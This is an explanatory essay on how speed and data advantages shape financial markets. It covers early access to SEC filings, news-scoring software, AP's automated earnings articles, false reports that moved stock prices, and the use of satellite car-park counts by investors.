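The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, publishes company filings through an online system called EDGAR. According to *EDGAR Dissemination* (2014), the public once had to wait 24 to 48 hours for a filing unless they paid for a faster service. By 2014 the wait was usually under a minute, but paying customers still had an advantage. An SEC contractor sent filings to about forty subscribers, who paid roughly $15,000 a year, and technical delays often made the same filings appear slightly later on the public website.

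*Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) timed the release of the forms on which company insiders report trades in their own company's shares. Most of these forms reached subscribers before they were posted publicly. The lead ranged from nothing to more than a minute in a sample of over 18,000 filings, according to IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014). Prices, trading volume and spreads began to respond about 30 seconds before the public posting. The change in spreads fits Glosten and Milgrom's account of adverse selection. The SEC investigated after seeing the study and agreed to end the subscribers' advantage.

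The length of the delay was largely random, so Jackson, Jiang and Mitts (2014) could use it as an experiment in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* They recorded when filings of all types reached subscribers and the public between June and October 2014. Early access was worthless for most filings, because people traded the company's shares during the delay in only 3,394 of 42,619 cases. Where people did trade, each additional 100 seconds of delay gave subscribers an opportunity to earn six to nine basis points.

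Prices absorbed these filings far more slowly than they did the Michigan index. They hardly moved in the first 100 seconds and took five or six minutes of trading to reflect half of a filing's eventual effect. One likely reason is that a program can compare a single number with economists' forecasts almost instantly, while a filing takes some interpretation. Early readers also seem to have spread out their orders to hide what they knew, as the single informed trader does in Kyle's model. Jackson and colleagues found that prices took in more information during the predictable part of the delay than during the unexpected part.

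Latecomers fared worse with these filings than with the Michigan index. When subscribers received a filing more than 100 seconds before the public, 20% to 30% of the price movement after the public posting reversed within four days. There was no such reversal after shorter delays. The public apparently pushed the price too far because they didn't know that others had already traded on the news.

The subscribers' lead shrank quickly after the Wall Street Journal revealed it in October 2014. Early access was also possible through one of the SEC's file servers. That server had never rejected the researchers' requests for lack of capacity before the article appeared, but afterward it often did because 50 other users were already connected.

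### Press releases sent straight to traders' computers

Companies also announce earnings and takeovers through press-release services, some of which sold direct feeds to high-frequency firms. Business Wire (2014) stopped licensing its feed to such firms in February 2014, after a Wall Street Journal article and a consultation with Warren Buffett, whose company owns it. It said that it sent its releases to everyone simultaneously, so these firms had never had a time advantage. According to Carrier Management (2014), Business Wire had been in talks with Schneiderman's office since October 2013.

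Fast traders could still have an advantage even if Business Wire is right about the timing. If a release goes out to all recipients at the same instant, a program connected directly to the feed can trade on it while a person is still reading the headline.

Marketwired made a similar agreement. PR Newswire kept its direct feeds but required recipients to certify that they would not use them for high-frequency trading, according to an announcement from the attorney general carried by Finextra. PR Newswire also agreed to advise companies that publish news at the end of the trading day to wait until after 4:00:00 p.m., so that nobody could trade on the news in the milliseconds after the closing bell.

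### Turning an article into numbers

A simple program can trade on a consumer index, but it cannot do much with a news article until something converts the words into numbers. News analytics companies do this and sell the results. RavenPack, one of the main vendors, used software to score every article on the Dow Jones newswire and delivered the scores about 300 milliseconds after publication.

The software first identified the companies in an article and, where it could, the type of event and each company's part in it. It then gave each company a relevance score from 0 to 100. In a report on a completed takeover, the buyer would score 100, while a bank that advised on the deal would score around 20. If the software could not classify an article, a company named in the headline scored between 90 and 100. A separate score measured tone from 0 (very bad news) to 100 (very good), with 50 as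 neutral. A trader's program could then, for example, buy whenever relevance was at least 90 and tone was above 70. Language models, which came later, can use much more of an article's context.

Good news tends to raise a share price whether or not software has scored it, so a simple comparison of scores and prices can't show whether the scores themselves affect prices. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, used RavenPack's mistakes to separate the effect of the scores from that of the news. The company launched its service in April 2009, released improved versions in 2011 and 2012, and ran each version on older articles too. For every article, the researchers therefore had the score traders saw at the time and a more accurate one produced later. The two versions disagreed about whether an article was highly relevant in 24,963 cases, or roughly 3% of the sample,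 according to a column about the research (von Beschwitz and colleagues, 2015).

The main comparison uses articles that the latest version of the software rated as highly relevant. The original version had also rated most of them highly but had mistakenly given some a low score. The two groups contained news of similar importance, and share prices responded to them in much the same way over the longer run, but traders' programs received different signals about them.

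When the original score was right, more of the two-minute price movement happened in the first five seconds than after overlooked articles. The difference was 1.3 percentage points, or a tenth of the average, which implies an average of about 13%. Trading volume was also more concentrated in those seconds, and spreads widened more, probably because market makers feared trading with someone whose software had already read the news. The scores thus made prices respond sooner and trading temporarily more expensive, although most of the price movement still came after the first five seconds.

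The original software also made errors in the other direction, sometimes giving a high score to an article that barely concerned the company. Programs reacted anyway, moving the share price in the direction of the article's tone, and the price began to return after about 30 seconds. In a later version of their study, von Beschwitz and colleagues (2018) describe these distortions as small. They also found that the scores affected the market most when the news came from a press release, which is timelier than other articles and easier for software to interpret.

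The two groups of articles might still have differed in some way the researchers had missed. To check, they repeated the tests on articles from 2004 to early 2009, which RavenPack had scored only afterwards, so no trader could have used the scores at the time. The differences in price reactions were not significant in that period, but they appeared when the service went live. The study measures the influence of only one vendor, so the combined effect of all news-reading software, including what funds build for themselves, is probably larger.

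Von Beschwitz and colleagues call the advantage from news analytics "fairly earned", unlike an early look at survey data, because other traders can also get the underlying articles. But a market maker with an outdated offer loses as much to a trader whose software read the news two seconds faster as to one who received it two seconds early.

### Companies that write for software

Once programs read company reports, their writers have a reason to consider how a program will score them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used EDGAR's download records to estimate what share of each company's readers were programs. Companies with more machine readers produced reports that were easier for programs to process, for example with tables that a program could separate from the text.

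They also chose their words differently. Simple programs judge tone by counting words from a list of negative terms. General-purpose lists work poorly for company reports because they include words such as "tax" and "liability" that are routine in accounting. In 2011 two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list designed for financial documents, and it became a standard tool. Cao and his colleagues found that after the list was published, companies with many machine readers cut back on the words in it, relative to words that only an older general list counted as negative. Companies with few machine readers changed less.

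Such editing can make a report score better even if the business hasn't improved. It misleads traders who rely on the published list more than it misleads those who can afford to develop their own methods, so a free tool may become less useful as companies learn how it works. Software also began to write some of the news articles about earnings that other software read.

### The false tweet of April 2013

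On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1% within about three minutes, erasing about $136 billion of market value. The agency and the White House denied the report, and prices soon returned to near their earlier level.

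A program that scored tweets would have rated the message as important and very bad news from a reliable source. Some commentators blamed such programs for the fall, while others mainly blamed human traders. The dispute can't be settled from the price record, because people can also sell within seconds of reading an alarming headline, and many programs sell in response to falling prices without reading any news. Market makers who withdraw their offers in a panic make the fall steeper.

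The fastest readers could profit even though the tweet was false. Suppose a fund tracking the index trades at $100.00 a share when the tweet appears. A program sells 10,000 borrowed shares at $99.95, other traders follow, and the price drops to $99.00. If the program buys the shares back at $99.40 during the recovery, it makes $5,500. Much of the loss falls on people who sold near the bottom. They may include investors who never saw the tweet but had left a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level.

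A trader can guard against false reports by having the program wait for a second news agency to confirm the story. But most alarming reports from a major agency are true, and each time the program waits, faster rivals trade first. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that traders reacted more strongly to RavenPack's scores in industries where the scores had been accurate. Trusting a source with a good record is usually sensible, but it also made the agency's account a powerful tool for anyone who could break into it.

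## Earnings articles written by software

Listed US companies report their earnings every quarter, but news agencies once had enough reporters to cover only a few hundred of them. Robo-journalism, in which software writes news articles from structured data, extended coverage to thousands more. Unlike the scores that news analytics companies sell to traders, these articles went to newspapers and free websites, so in principle they could narrow the gap between professional and retail investors. The Associated Press (AP) introduced the automated articles gradually, which let researchers measure some of their effects.

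### From a table of figures to an article

In 2014 AP announced that it would automate most of its articles on US corporate earnings. Its journalists had been writing about 300 each quarter, largely by reworking numbers from company releases, according to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*. AP expected software to produce up to 4,400 a quarter, each 150 to 300 words long.

AP relied on two other companies. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research collected the figures AP wanted from press releases, regulatory filings and share prices and put them into a data feed. Wordsmith, a program from the company Automated Insights, turned the feed into text. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how the AP editor Philana Patterson and her colleagues worked out the rules. They listed what a reporter would look for in the numbers, such as whether the company made a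 profit and whether it did better than analysts had forecast. They then chose a handful of storylines and set exact ranges for what counted as a large or small difference from the forecast. These ranges determined the article's wording and structure, and whether a missed forecast went in the headline.

Simmons (2017) reprints a November 2016 article about Inventure Foods, a snack maker. The company had lost 13 cents a share, while analysts had expected it to earn 3 cents. Its revenue was $66.5 million, against a forecast of $74.7 million. The headline gave the loss, and the missed forecasts followed in the text. Two years earlier, the company had made a profit of 11 cents a share, against a forecast of 13 cents, and the headline gave the missed forecast. A program can choose between these angles by checking first for a loss and then for earnings below the forecast, and leading with the first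 one it finds.

The articles did not explain why a company had done well or badly. AP avoided making them more analytical because it feared mistakes, according to Nieman Reports. AP journalists always added their own reporting for 80 companies and reviewed the articles on another 220. Thousands of smaller companies got only the templated article.

### What happened to trading

Press coverage is hard to study because journalists choose companies with important news, which would attract traders anyway. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu saw that AP's automation avoided much of this problem. AP extended its coverage because software was cheap, regardless of a company's earnings that quarter, and the articles contained only public information.

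The three researchers examined 2,268 companies with a median market value of $250 million between early 2012 and late 2015, according to the Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*. Over that period, AP's coverage grew from about 400 companies a quarter to more than 4,000. Nieman Lab reported that 57% of these companies had received no AP coverage before automation.

The new coverage began in October 2014 and spread in stages, mostly from larger companies to smaller ones. So in each quarter the researchers could compare companies that had articles with those that did not have them yet, and with the roughly one-third that never got any. They excluded 210 very prominent companies that AP's journalists had always covered.

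Suppose trading after earnings announcements rises by 15% at the newly covered companies and by 4% at the others. The 4% reflects market-wide changes, so the estimated effect of the articles is the remaining 11 percentage points. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the articles. Before automation, their trends were similar except in one late group of 23 companies, and excluding that group barely changed the results.

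Trading in a company's shares within two days of its earnings announcement rose by an average of 11% once AP's automated coverage began, Simmons reports. A 2016 version of the study put the increase at about 38%, according to Nieman Lab, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In that earlier version, the increase kept growing for several quarters, which suggests that investors took time to notice the articles.

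The market in these shares also became deeper, meaning people could trade more of them without moving the price. The extra trading seems to have come from retail investors. The researchers inferred this from trade records, because US brokers often send retail orders to off-exchange firms, which improve the price by a fraction of a cent, while institutions usually trade at whole or half cents. This method misses some retail orders, and the researchers could not observe who had read an article. Prices adjusted to the earnings news at the same speed as before.

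AP collaborated with the researchers and had invested in Automated Insights, so it had an interest in a favourable result. This warrants some caution, but the main measurements come from market records that AP did not control.

Kyle's model offers one explanation for the deeper market. If more people trade for reasons unrelated to special knowledge, market makers learn less from each order and move the price less in response. With the figures used earlier, an 11% increase in the typical size of uninformed orders, from 10,000 shares to 11,100, cuts the price effect of a 1,000-share order from 10 cents to about 9. But it also raises the informed trader's expected profit from $10,000 to $11,100. Uninformed traders as a group lose the additional $1,100, though their loss per share stays the same. If AP's articles worked this way, they made an order of a given size cheaper to trade and gave better-informed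 traders more orders to profit from.

### Prices move before the article appears

Simmons reports that Blankespoor suggested two reasons why articles without new facts could increase trading. The articles may introduce a company to people who had never heard of it. They also make an investment easier to follow, so someone who expects a readable summary every quarter may be more willing to own the shares. Neither reason requires readers to know anything that other traders don't.

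The articles usually appeared a few hours after the company's own announcement. In October 2014 Inventure released its results at about 8 a.m., and AP's article followed at 10:40, more than an hour after the stock market opened. Professional investors had the figures "within seconds", deHaan told the Foster School of Business.

A few seconds can matter a great deal when trading on earnings news. *Warp Speed Price Moves* (Christensen, Timmermann and Veliyev, 2024) studied 50 of the most heavily traded US shares from 2008 to 2020. It tested a simple rule for announcements made after the market's 4 p.m. close: buy if earnings beat the forecast, sell short if they missed it, and close the position at 6:30 p.m.

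| How the trader gets into the position | Average return per trade |
|---|---|
| At the first price after the announcement | 1.80% |
| Halfway between the bid and the ask | 1.50% |
| At the bid or ask actually on offer | 0.72% |
| At the bid or ask five seconds later | 0.41% |
| After a longer delay | Not statistically significant |

These averages overstate the profits in later years. Between 2008 and 2015, a trader could wait ten seconds and still make 0.80%. From 2016 to 2020, the rule earned no significant profit after the spread, even without a delay.

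The companies that AP newly covered were much smaller, and their prices may have adjusted more slowly, but slower traders could not necessarily profit from the delay. Christensen and colleagues cite research by Grégoire and Martineau on a broader set of companies, in which after-hours spreads were so wide that even someone who knew the later closing price could not have profited after trading costs. Market makers can raise or lower their quotes after an announcement before anybody trades at the old ones.

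*Earnings Price Discovery Outside Regular Hours* (Dubach, 2026) measured price reactions to 29,907 earnings releases by companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small US companies. When a company published its results after the close, trading until 8 p.m. accounted for 42% of the price change up to the next day's close. In 2024–2026, about two-thirds of the change had taken place by the time the market opened the next morning, leaving about a third for the regular trading day.

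Someone who reads about the results over breakfast cannot count on earning the remaining third of the price movement. That movement may reflect what analysts write that morning or other news, and it can go in either direction. If a share rises from $20 to $21 on good earnings before the article appears, the $21 price already includes the good news, so a reader who buys only because earnings beat the forecast has no advantage. Buying at $21 does little harm to someone who wants to own the company for ten years, and a deeper market may even save that person some money.

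AP's articles therefore made retail investors aware of more companies but did not make them faster. The articles also provided little analysis, which seems to be what makes an earnings article useful for judging a share's value. Nicholas Guest studied Wall Street Journal articles on S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2015 and found that those with more analysis improved price discovery, while those that mostly repeated the company's wording helped investors less (Roush, 2017, *Study*). Professionals also seem to value fuller reporting. *Large Idiosyncratic Information Shocks and the Informativeness of Journalists' Stories* (2024) found that institutional investors' trading responded more to full articles than to short news flashes.

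AP's main purpose was not to reduce inequality between investors. Its business editor, Lisa Gibbs, told Nieman Reports that the typical reader was more likely to have shopped at Walmart than to own its shares.

### Faster summaries for subscribers

Language models can do things AP's templates could not, such as picking out the reasons a company gives for a poor quarter. Reuters now uses them for its earnings coverage, which it supplies to financial professionals through products from LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange. Its Super Summaries appear within minutes of an announcement and cover the results, the company's outlook, what drove the figures, and analysts' ratings. A journalist reviews each one, according to LSEG (2025). Reuters plans to add 10,000 companies in three years and had added more than 3,600 when its technology chief described the service (Ramachandran, in *The tools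 that keep Reuters journalists*).

Reuters uses a program called Fact Genie to extract news from press releases for its fastest alerts. Reuters can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds (Roush, 2026, *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence*). That is far faster than AP's 2014 articles, but it may still be too slow for readers to profit from trading the most heavily traded shares. In the study by Christensen and colleagues, the average profit became statistically insignificant with a delay of more than five seconds. A fund whose own program reads the company's release doesn't need to wait for the alert.

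Other news companies automate different parts of the work. According to Digital Content Next, Bloomberg built Cyborg, a program that extracts the main facts from earnings reports, and AP used software to transcribe video as well as to write about earnings. Bloomberg began putting AI-written summaries on its articles in January 2025. *Dow Jones strikes deal with AI company* (Roush, 2026) reports that Dow Jones Newswires was the first part of its parent company, News Corp, to adopt a system from the start-up Symbolic.ai. The system transcribes recordings, extracts information from documents, and helps with newsletters and fact-checking, according to MediaPost's *AI Teammate*.

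AP's automation mainly added articles that anybody could read for free. Reuters' version also covers smaller companies, but its subscribers get the coverage first, with more explanation than AP's templates offered. Retail investors can now have a chatbot summarise a company's earnings release, so subscribers' lasting advantage is more likely to be speed than the summary itself.

### Wrong numbers and wrong summaries

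AP's editors checked every automated article in the service's first quarter, but later most articles were published without a human check. By 2015 AP had traced two published errors to the software's rules, and almost all the others came from wrong data. Patterson told Nieman Reports that the error rate was lower than when people wrote the articles, but she gave no figures.

The best-known error concerned Netflix. In July 2015 the company split each of its shares into seven, but the data sent to Wordsmith, AP's software, did not account for the split. The article reported that the share price had fallen by 71% and that earnings per share had missed the forecast. An investor who had owned one share at the start of the year now had seven, each worth 29% of the old price, or 203% in total. Adjusted for the split, the price had roughly doubled. AP corrected the article, but uncorrected copies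 remained on other websites. Wordsmith had no rule to hold back an article when a figure looked implausible.

A language model can introduce an error even when its source is correct. In March 2025, a Bloomberg article accurately reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars, possibly that day, but the AI summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Bloomberg had by then corrected at least three dozen AI summaries that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). The Washington Times (2025) found that Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 articles after publication. These counts don't give an error rate without the total number of summaries.

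Bloomberg said its specialists evaluate the summaries to improve the model. At Reuters, journalists edit and verify what the tools produce, according to Ramachandran. When an alert goes out in six seconds, a person has time to compare one figure with the press release but can hardly notice that the release leaves something out.

### False reports that moved prices

On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with an AI image generator, spread on Twitter, partly through an account that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. AI made the forgery easy to produce, but a false tweet about the White House, sent from AP's real account in 2013, had moved the index about three times as far without any picture.

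A much larger movement on 7 April 2025 seems to have happened without AI-made content. Posts on X (formerly Twitter) claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett had only given a noncommittal answer when a television interviewer asked about a pause. The business channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, down more than 4% earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3%. The White House then denied the report, and the index quickly lost its gains.

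As with the 2013 tweet, it is impossible to tell from prices alone how much of the jump came from programs that read headlines. People who bought near the top and sold after the denial lost money. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs and the index closed above its peak from the morning of the false report, so buyers who had held on did better.

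## Satellite images, payment records and the advantage of size

From about 2010, investors could buy records of shoppers' parking and spending instead of waiting for a retailer to report its quarterly sales. Such records are a form of alternative data, which is information about companies from outside their own reports, such as satellite images, card payments, email receipts and the locations of mobile phones. An investor who learns from such data that a retailer has had a bad quarter can sell its shares days before the announcement, so a lead of a few microseconds hardly matters. The harder part is paying for the data and employing people who can turn it into a forecast.

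Before investors used satellite images to track shops, Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, regularly flew over car parks and counted cars to see how his shops were doing, according to *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025).

### From a car park to a trade

In early 2011, the US company RS Metrics began selling counts of cars in satellite images. Katona and his colleagues obtained its records for 44 large US retailers up to 2017, which contained 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 shops.

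For each shop, RS Metrics draws a boundary around the spaces that customers are most likely to use. It rarely moves the boundary, so nearly all the variation comes from the number of cars. Software counts the cars, and people check the counts. At 11:03 a.m. on 19 September 2016, for example, cars filled 146 of the 540 spaces at a Target shop in Richmond, California.

One image is of little use, so the researchers averaged each shop's counts over the quarter and added up the averages. They compared the total with the same quarter a year earlier to remove seasonal effects, using only shops with images from both quarters. At 1,210 Target shops in the third quarter of 2016, cars filled 156,977 of 595,340 spaces, or 26.37%. This fill rate was down from 26.94% a year earlier, a fall of about 2.1% in relative terms.

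When growth in the fill rate was 4.9 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, sales growth at existing shops was 0.8 points higher on average. This held after the researchers accounted for the previous quarter's sales growth and the share's recent return. Target's decline would therefore lower a forecast of its sales growth by about a third of a percentage point. Emptier car parks were a much stronger signal than fuller ones.

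The counts are rough. The satellites pass over most of the United States between late morning and early afternoon, so they miss evening shoppers, and they can't see into multi-storey car parks or through clouds. On average, RS Metrics covered 58% of a retailer's shops.

Even so, a simple trading rule based on them was profitable. The rule was to buy the 25% of retailers whose fill rates had grown most, sell short the 25% whose fill rates had fallen most, and hold both for the three days around the earnings announcement. The first group had an abnormal return of 1.66% and the second had one of -3.10%, a difference of 4.76 percentage points. Fees for borrowing the shares barely reduced this difference. Target's 2.1% decline would probably not have triggered a trade, because 25% of all observations were declines of more than 3.4%.

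### Who was on each side

Starting about five trading days before the announcement, short sellers borrowed more shares of the retailers with the worst traffic. Retail investors were, on balance, buying the same shares. They could not easily copy the short sellers, because the public receives figures on short positions only twice a month, with a delay. Prices hardly moved before the announcement, so retail investors got no warning from them either.

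Katona and colleagues tested whether the satellite data had caused this by comparing each covered retailer with two or three competitors of similar size that RS Metrics did not cover. After coverage began, short selling predicted bad results more accurately, and retail investors' buying predicted good results less accurately. When retail investors' net buying was one standard deviation higher, the return around the announcement was 2.6 percentage points lower than before coverage, relative to the competitors.

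Spreads also widened before announcements, by 19% of their average, and most clearly for smaller, younger and more volatile retailers. Glosten and Milgrom's model predicts this when a larger share of traders is informed. The wider spreads raised trading costs for everyone who traded these shares in those weeks.

The wider spread is the more reliable result because it doesn't depend on identifying retail orders. The researchers identified those orders from fractions of a cent in trade prices, as in the study of AP's articles. In a later experiment with real trades, this method missed about 65% of retail trades. RS Metrics also chose which retailers to cover, so coverage was not random. Katona and his co-authors do not claim that every dollar the short sellers gained came from an individual investor.

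### Better prices and more careful managers

Katona and his colleagues found no average improvement in price accuracy to compensate other investors. About three years after coverage started, however, prices began to reflect more of the news before it was announced, a change they attribute to wider use of the data. The delay fits Kyle's model, in which a single informed trader reveals information slowly and competition speeds up the process. Quartz noted that the data had been on sale for eight years and could still be traded on profitably, although it expected new suppliers to drive down the price of access.

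Zhu (2019), in *Big Data as a Governance Mechanism*, studied satellite images and online purchase records and found a clearer improvement. She compared companies that sell to consumers, which these data mostly cover, with related companies that don't. Once the data became available, share prices contained more information about future earnings.

The oil market provides separate evidence that prices reflect satellite data. Traders can use satellite images to estimate how much crude oil is in storage, but the estimates are less accurate in cloudy weeks. Katona and his colleagues report that Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon found that the oil price reacts more to the US government's inventory figures after cloudy weeks. In clear weeks, traders apparently already know much of the information in the official figures.

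Zhu found that managers behaved differently too. They traded less opportunistically in their own companies' shares, presumably because the price already contained much of what they knew, and made better decisions about where to invest and what to sell. A sales figure that arrives a few weeks early is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, but it can have social value if it leads a company to close failing shops sooner.

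A company's accounts may also become more reliable when outsiders can check them against traffic. Ma, Mergenthaler and Pan (2026), in *Do Earnings Have Information Content in the Era of Alternative Data?*, found better reporting quality and fewer corrections of past revenue after satellite coverage began. Prices also reacted 29% more strongly to a given amount of unexpected earnings. This seems to contradict Zhu, since news that is already in the price should not move it again. Both can be true if less of the earnings figure comes as a surprise but investors trust the surprising part more.

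### Stock pickers whose knowledge lost value

Professional investors without the data could lose as well. *Displaced by Big Data?* (Bonelli and Foucault, 2024) examined the holdings of 3,962 US mutual funds from 2009 to 2020. It scored each fund's skill with each share by multiplying how far the share's weight in the fund exceeded its weight in the market by the share's later return, after removing the part due to movements of the whole market. If a fund puts 3% of its money into a retailer that makes up 1% of the market, and the remaining return is 10%, the choice adds 0.2 percentage points to the fund's return.

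In theory, satellite data could either help or hurt fund managers. A manager who understands a retailer's new products might benefit when the data make the price a better guide to current sales, because less uncertainty would remain about everything other than those products. But if the manager's expertise is mainly in judging sales, the data replace it.

The results point to replacement. After RS Metrics began covering a retailer, the average score over a one-year horizon fell by 0.106 percentage points relative to other shares. This drop is nearly a third of a standard deviation and about equal to the advantage that funds previously had in these shares. For a fund of the sample's average size, $1.5 billion, it would amount to about $1.6 million a year per covered retailer. Scores had not recovered four years later.

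The decline was largest for managers with the most traditional expertise. It was four to five times larger for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or its main cluster of shops, and 10 to 20 times larger for funds that specialised in the industry. Funds that had not been good at picking a retailer's shares showed no significant decline. Bonelli and Foucault could not see which funds bought the data, but the effect was weaker for funds whose prospectuses described quantitative methods.

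The number of funds holding a retailer that RS Metrics covered fell by about 20% relative to other shares, while about 10% more funds held shares in similar companies that it never covered. Many of these funds' clients are ordinary savers, so households that never pick shares themselves can bear part of the loss.

### A fixed cost and a growing gain

Analysing a dataset costs about the same whether the buyer trades with $500,000 or $50 million. Katona and his colleagues put the price of the satellite data at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, excluding processing.

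Suppose two funds each pay $300,000 a year for the same dataset. Every quarter, each fund puts 1% of its assets into the retailers with the best traffic, sells short an equal amount of those with the worst, and earns the 4.76% difference found in the study.

| | $50 million fund | $5 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount bought, and amount sold short, each quarter | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Gain per year | $95,200 | $9.52 million |
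| Cost of the data | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Result before trading and staff costs | −$204,800 | +$9.22 million |

The data cost the small fund 0.6% of its assets and the large one 0.006%. A fund that bets 1% of its assets on each side needs about $158 million in assets to break even. The small fund could break even by betting 3.15% on each side, but a few wrong forecasts would then hurt it much more.

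The gain does not grow indefinitely with fund size. A large fund's own orders move prices against it, though even if this halved its gain, the fund would still be about $4.5 million ahead. In Kyle's model, the most profitable order depends on how much uninformed trading there is to conceal it, not on the trader's wealth. A $50 billion fund could therefore not expect to earn ten times as much from the same 44 retailers.

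Staff are another largely fixed cost. Zhu told Knowledge at Wharton that at least 20% of hedge funds with more than $1 billion have several people who look for alternative datasets and work out how they relate to earnings. *Data Scientists on Wall Street* (2026) finds that employing more data scientists raises an institution's abnormal profits. Data scientists add more profit on a stock when they are concentrated in fewer of the institutions that hold it, as one would expect if rivals with the same skills compete the profit away.

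Small investors can share the cost by buying through an intermediary. RS Metrics' main competitor, Orbital Insight, began distributing its car counts through Bloomberg's terminals in 2018. But a signal that many people can buy is worth less to each of them, and raw data may not help people who can't interpret them. Zhu and her co-authors found in other research that individual investors often failed to trade on earnings news even when they had it in a readable form.

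### Information and wealth

If the gain from information grows with the amount invested, wealthier people have more reason to pay for it. Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2019) modelled the consequences in *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality*. In the model, investors differ in how much information they can process, and they choose which assets to study. More sophisticated investors hold more of an asset before it does well and less before it does badly. Less sophisticated investors expect that they will tend to get the worse purchases, so they hold less of the risky assets and miss part of the return.

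In the model, inequality grows when sophisticated investors pull further ahead, and also when everyone's capacity improves in the same proportion. Investors who start with more capacity gain more from the improvement, and their trades make the assets less attractive to other investors. The researchers found that the model could account for much of the change in US investors' capital income, and that changes in share ownership were consistent with it.

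Small differences in return accumulate. Suppose one household has $10,000 and earns 5% a year, while another has $1 million and earns 7%. If both reinvest everything for 30 years, the first will have about $43,000 and the second about $7.6 million. The richer household's wealth will have grown from 100 times the other's to about 176 times.

Better information is only one possible reason for such a difference. Wealthy households also take more risk and more often own private businesses, which can raise their returns without any information advantage. A household that holds an index fund for decades loses little to informed traders because it rarely trades. Mihet (2022), cited by Katona and his colleagues, argues on theoretical grounds that new financial technology can widen inequality if only sophisticated investors can afford private information.

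### Which companies the data describe

Data buyers also have more to gain from studying large companies. Suppose an investor learns that a share is worth 1% more than its price and can buy 0.5% of the company before the price adjusts. The gain is $5 million if the company is worth $100 billion, but only $5,000 if it is worth $100 million, which would not pay for much research. Bonelli and Foucault found that a company's market value was the only robust predictor of whether RS Metrics would cover it.

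In *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern across the US share market. They measured how well prices predict companies' later earnings, then used a model to remove the effects of growth and volatility and estimate how much data investors were using. Over about 50 years, that amount grew strongly for large, fast-growing companies and stagnated for most others. An earlier version reports that prices became no more informative, or became less so, for small companies and for those with low prices relative to their fundamentals.

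Their explanation is that the largest companies grew much larger relative to the rest, which made data about them more valuable, and that expected growth multiplied the effect. The estimates depend on the model being roughly right, since nobody can directly observe how much data investors process. Reporting practices are consistent with the estimates, however. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, found that in 2024 the largest quarter of companies filed longer reports than the smallest quarter but supplied far more of their figures in machine-readable form.

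This could affect how companies grow. *Big data in finance and the growth of large firms* (Begenau, Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2018) argues that large companies generate more data because they do more business and have longer histories, and that analysis of this data makes their shares less risky to own. Investors therefore accept a lower return. Suppose a new shop costs $1 million and will earn $95,000 a year. A company whose investors require 9% will build it, while one whose investors require 10% will not. The first company then grows, produces more data and attracts more analysis.

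The argument depends on analysis reducing uncertainty for investors in general. If only a few investors have the data, the others may demand a higher return for the risk of trading against them. *Is Information Risk Priced?* used cloud cover over car parks to measure this risk and found that retailers with more of the risk later had higher returns. Unequal access to data may therefore have made capital more expensive for those companies.

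### What data sellers can charge

Sellers of alternative data usually negotiate prices privately, so they can charge a large fund more than a small one and capture part of the large fund's advantage. They may also have reason to limit the number of buyers. In the earlier example based on Kyle's model, ten traders with the same knowledge together earn less than 60% of what one would earn alone. A seller could therefore charge one exclusive client more than it could collect from all ten.

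General financial data cost less per user but are harder to do without. A Bloomberg terminal, which combines prices, news, company data and messaging, cost roughly $30,000 a year in 2025. The $5 billion fund can easily afford that, but it is too expensive for most people who invest their own savings.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported in February 2024 that a few firms dominate the markets for benchmarks, credit ratings data and data-vendor services, and that customers may pay more than they would if competition worked better. Many customers need particular data and find it hard to switch suppliers. But the authority decided against major intervention, partly because it feared harming the quality and availability of data.

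The European Commission was more forceful when LSEG, which now also supplies data to AI products, bought Refinitiv, the former financial data business of Thomson Reuters. It began an in-depth investigation in 2020 and approved the deal in January 2021 on several conditions, including that LSEG continue to give competitors access to certain data and indices.

The effect of wider access depends on what the data describe. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2020), in *Long-Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, distinguish data about what an asset will be worth from data about other traders' demand. In their model, investors with little processing power mostly study the asset. As technology improves, they spend more effort studying other traders' orders, which helps them tell whether a price moved because of news or because somebody needed cash. They continue to do both in the long run. Data reduce the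 risk of an investment today, but the prospect of new data tomorrow makes its future price harder to predict, which limits how aggressively investors trade on what they know.

*Open data and financial market quality* extends Kyle's model to a market where a seller offers information about both an asset's value and uninformed traders' orders. Information about these orders reveals nothing about the asset's value, but it helps other traders plan against the uninformed ones. A seller with market power restricts access to it. If competition authorities require the seller to offer it to everyone on equal terms, more traders can use it against the uninformed. Opening up car counts would probably narrow the gap between investors, but doing the same with records of who is about to buy or sell could leave the least informed worse off.

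## Language models as readers of financial news

Satellite data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but anyone can read a headline and, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ask a chatbot what it means for a company's shares. Chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. If these models interpret news more accurately than most investors do, a cheap subscription could give an investor an information advantage.

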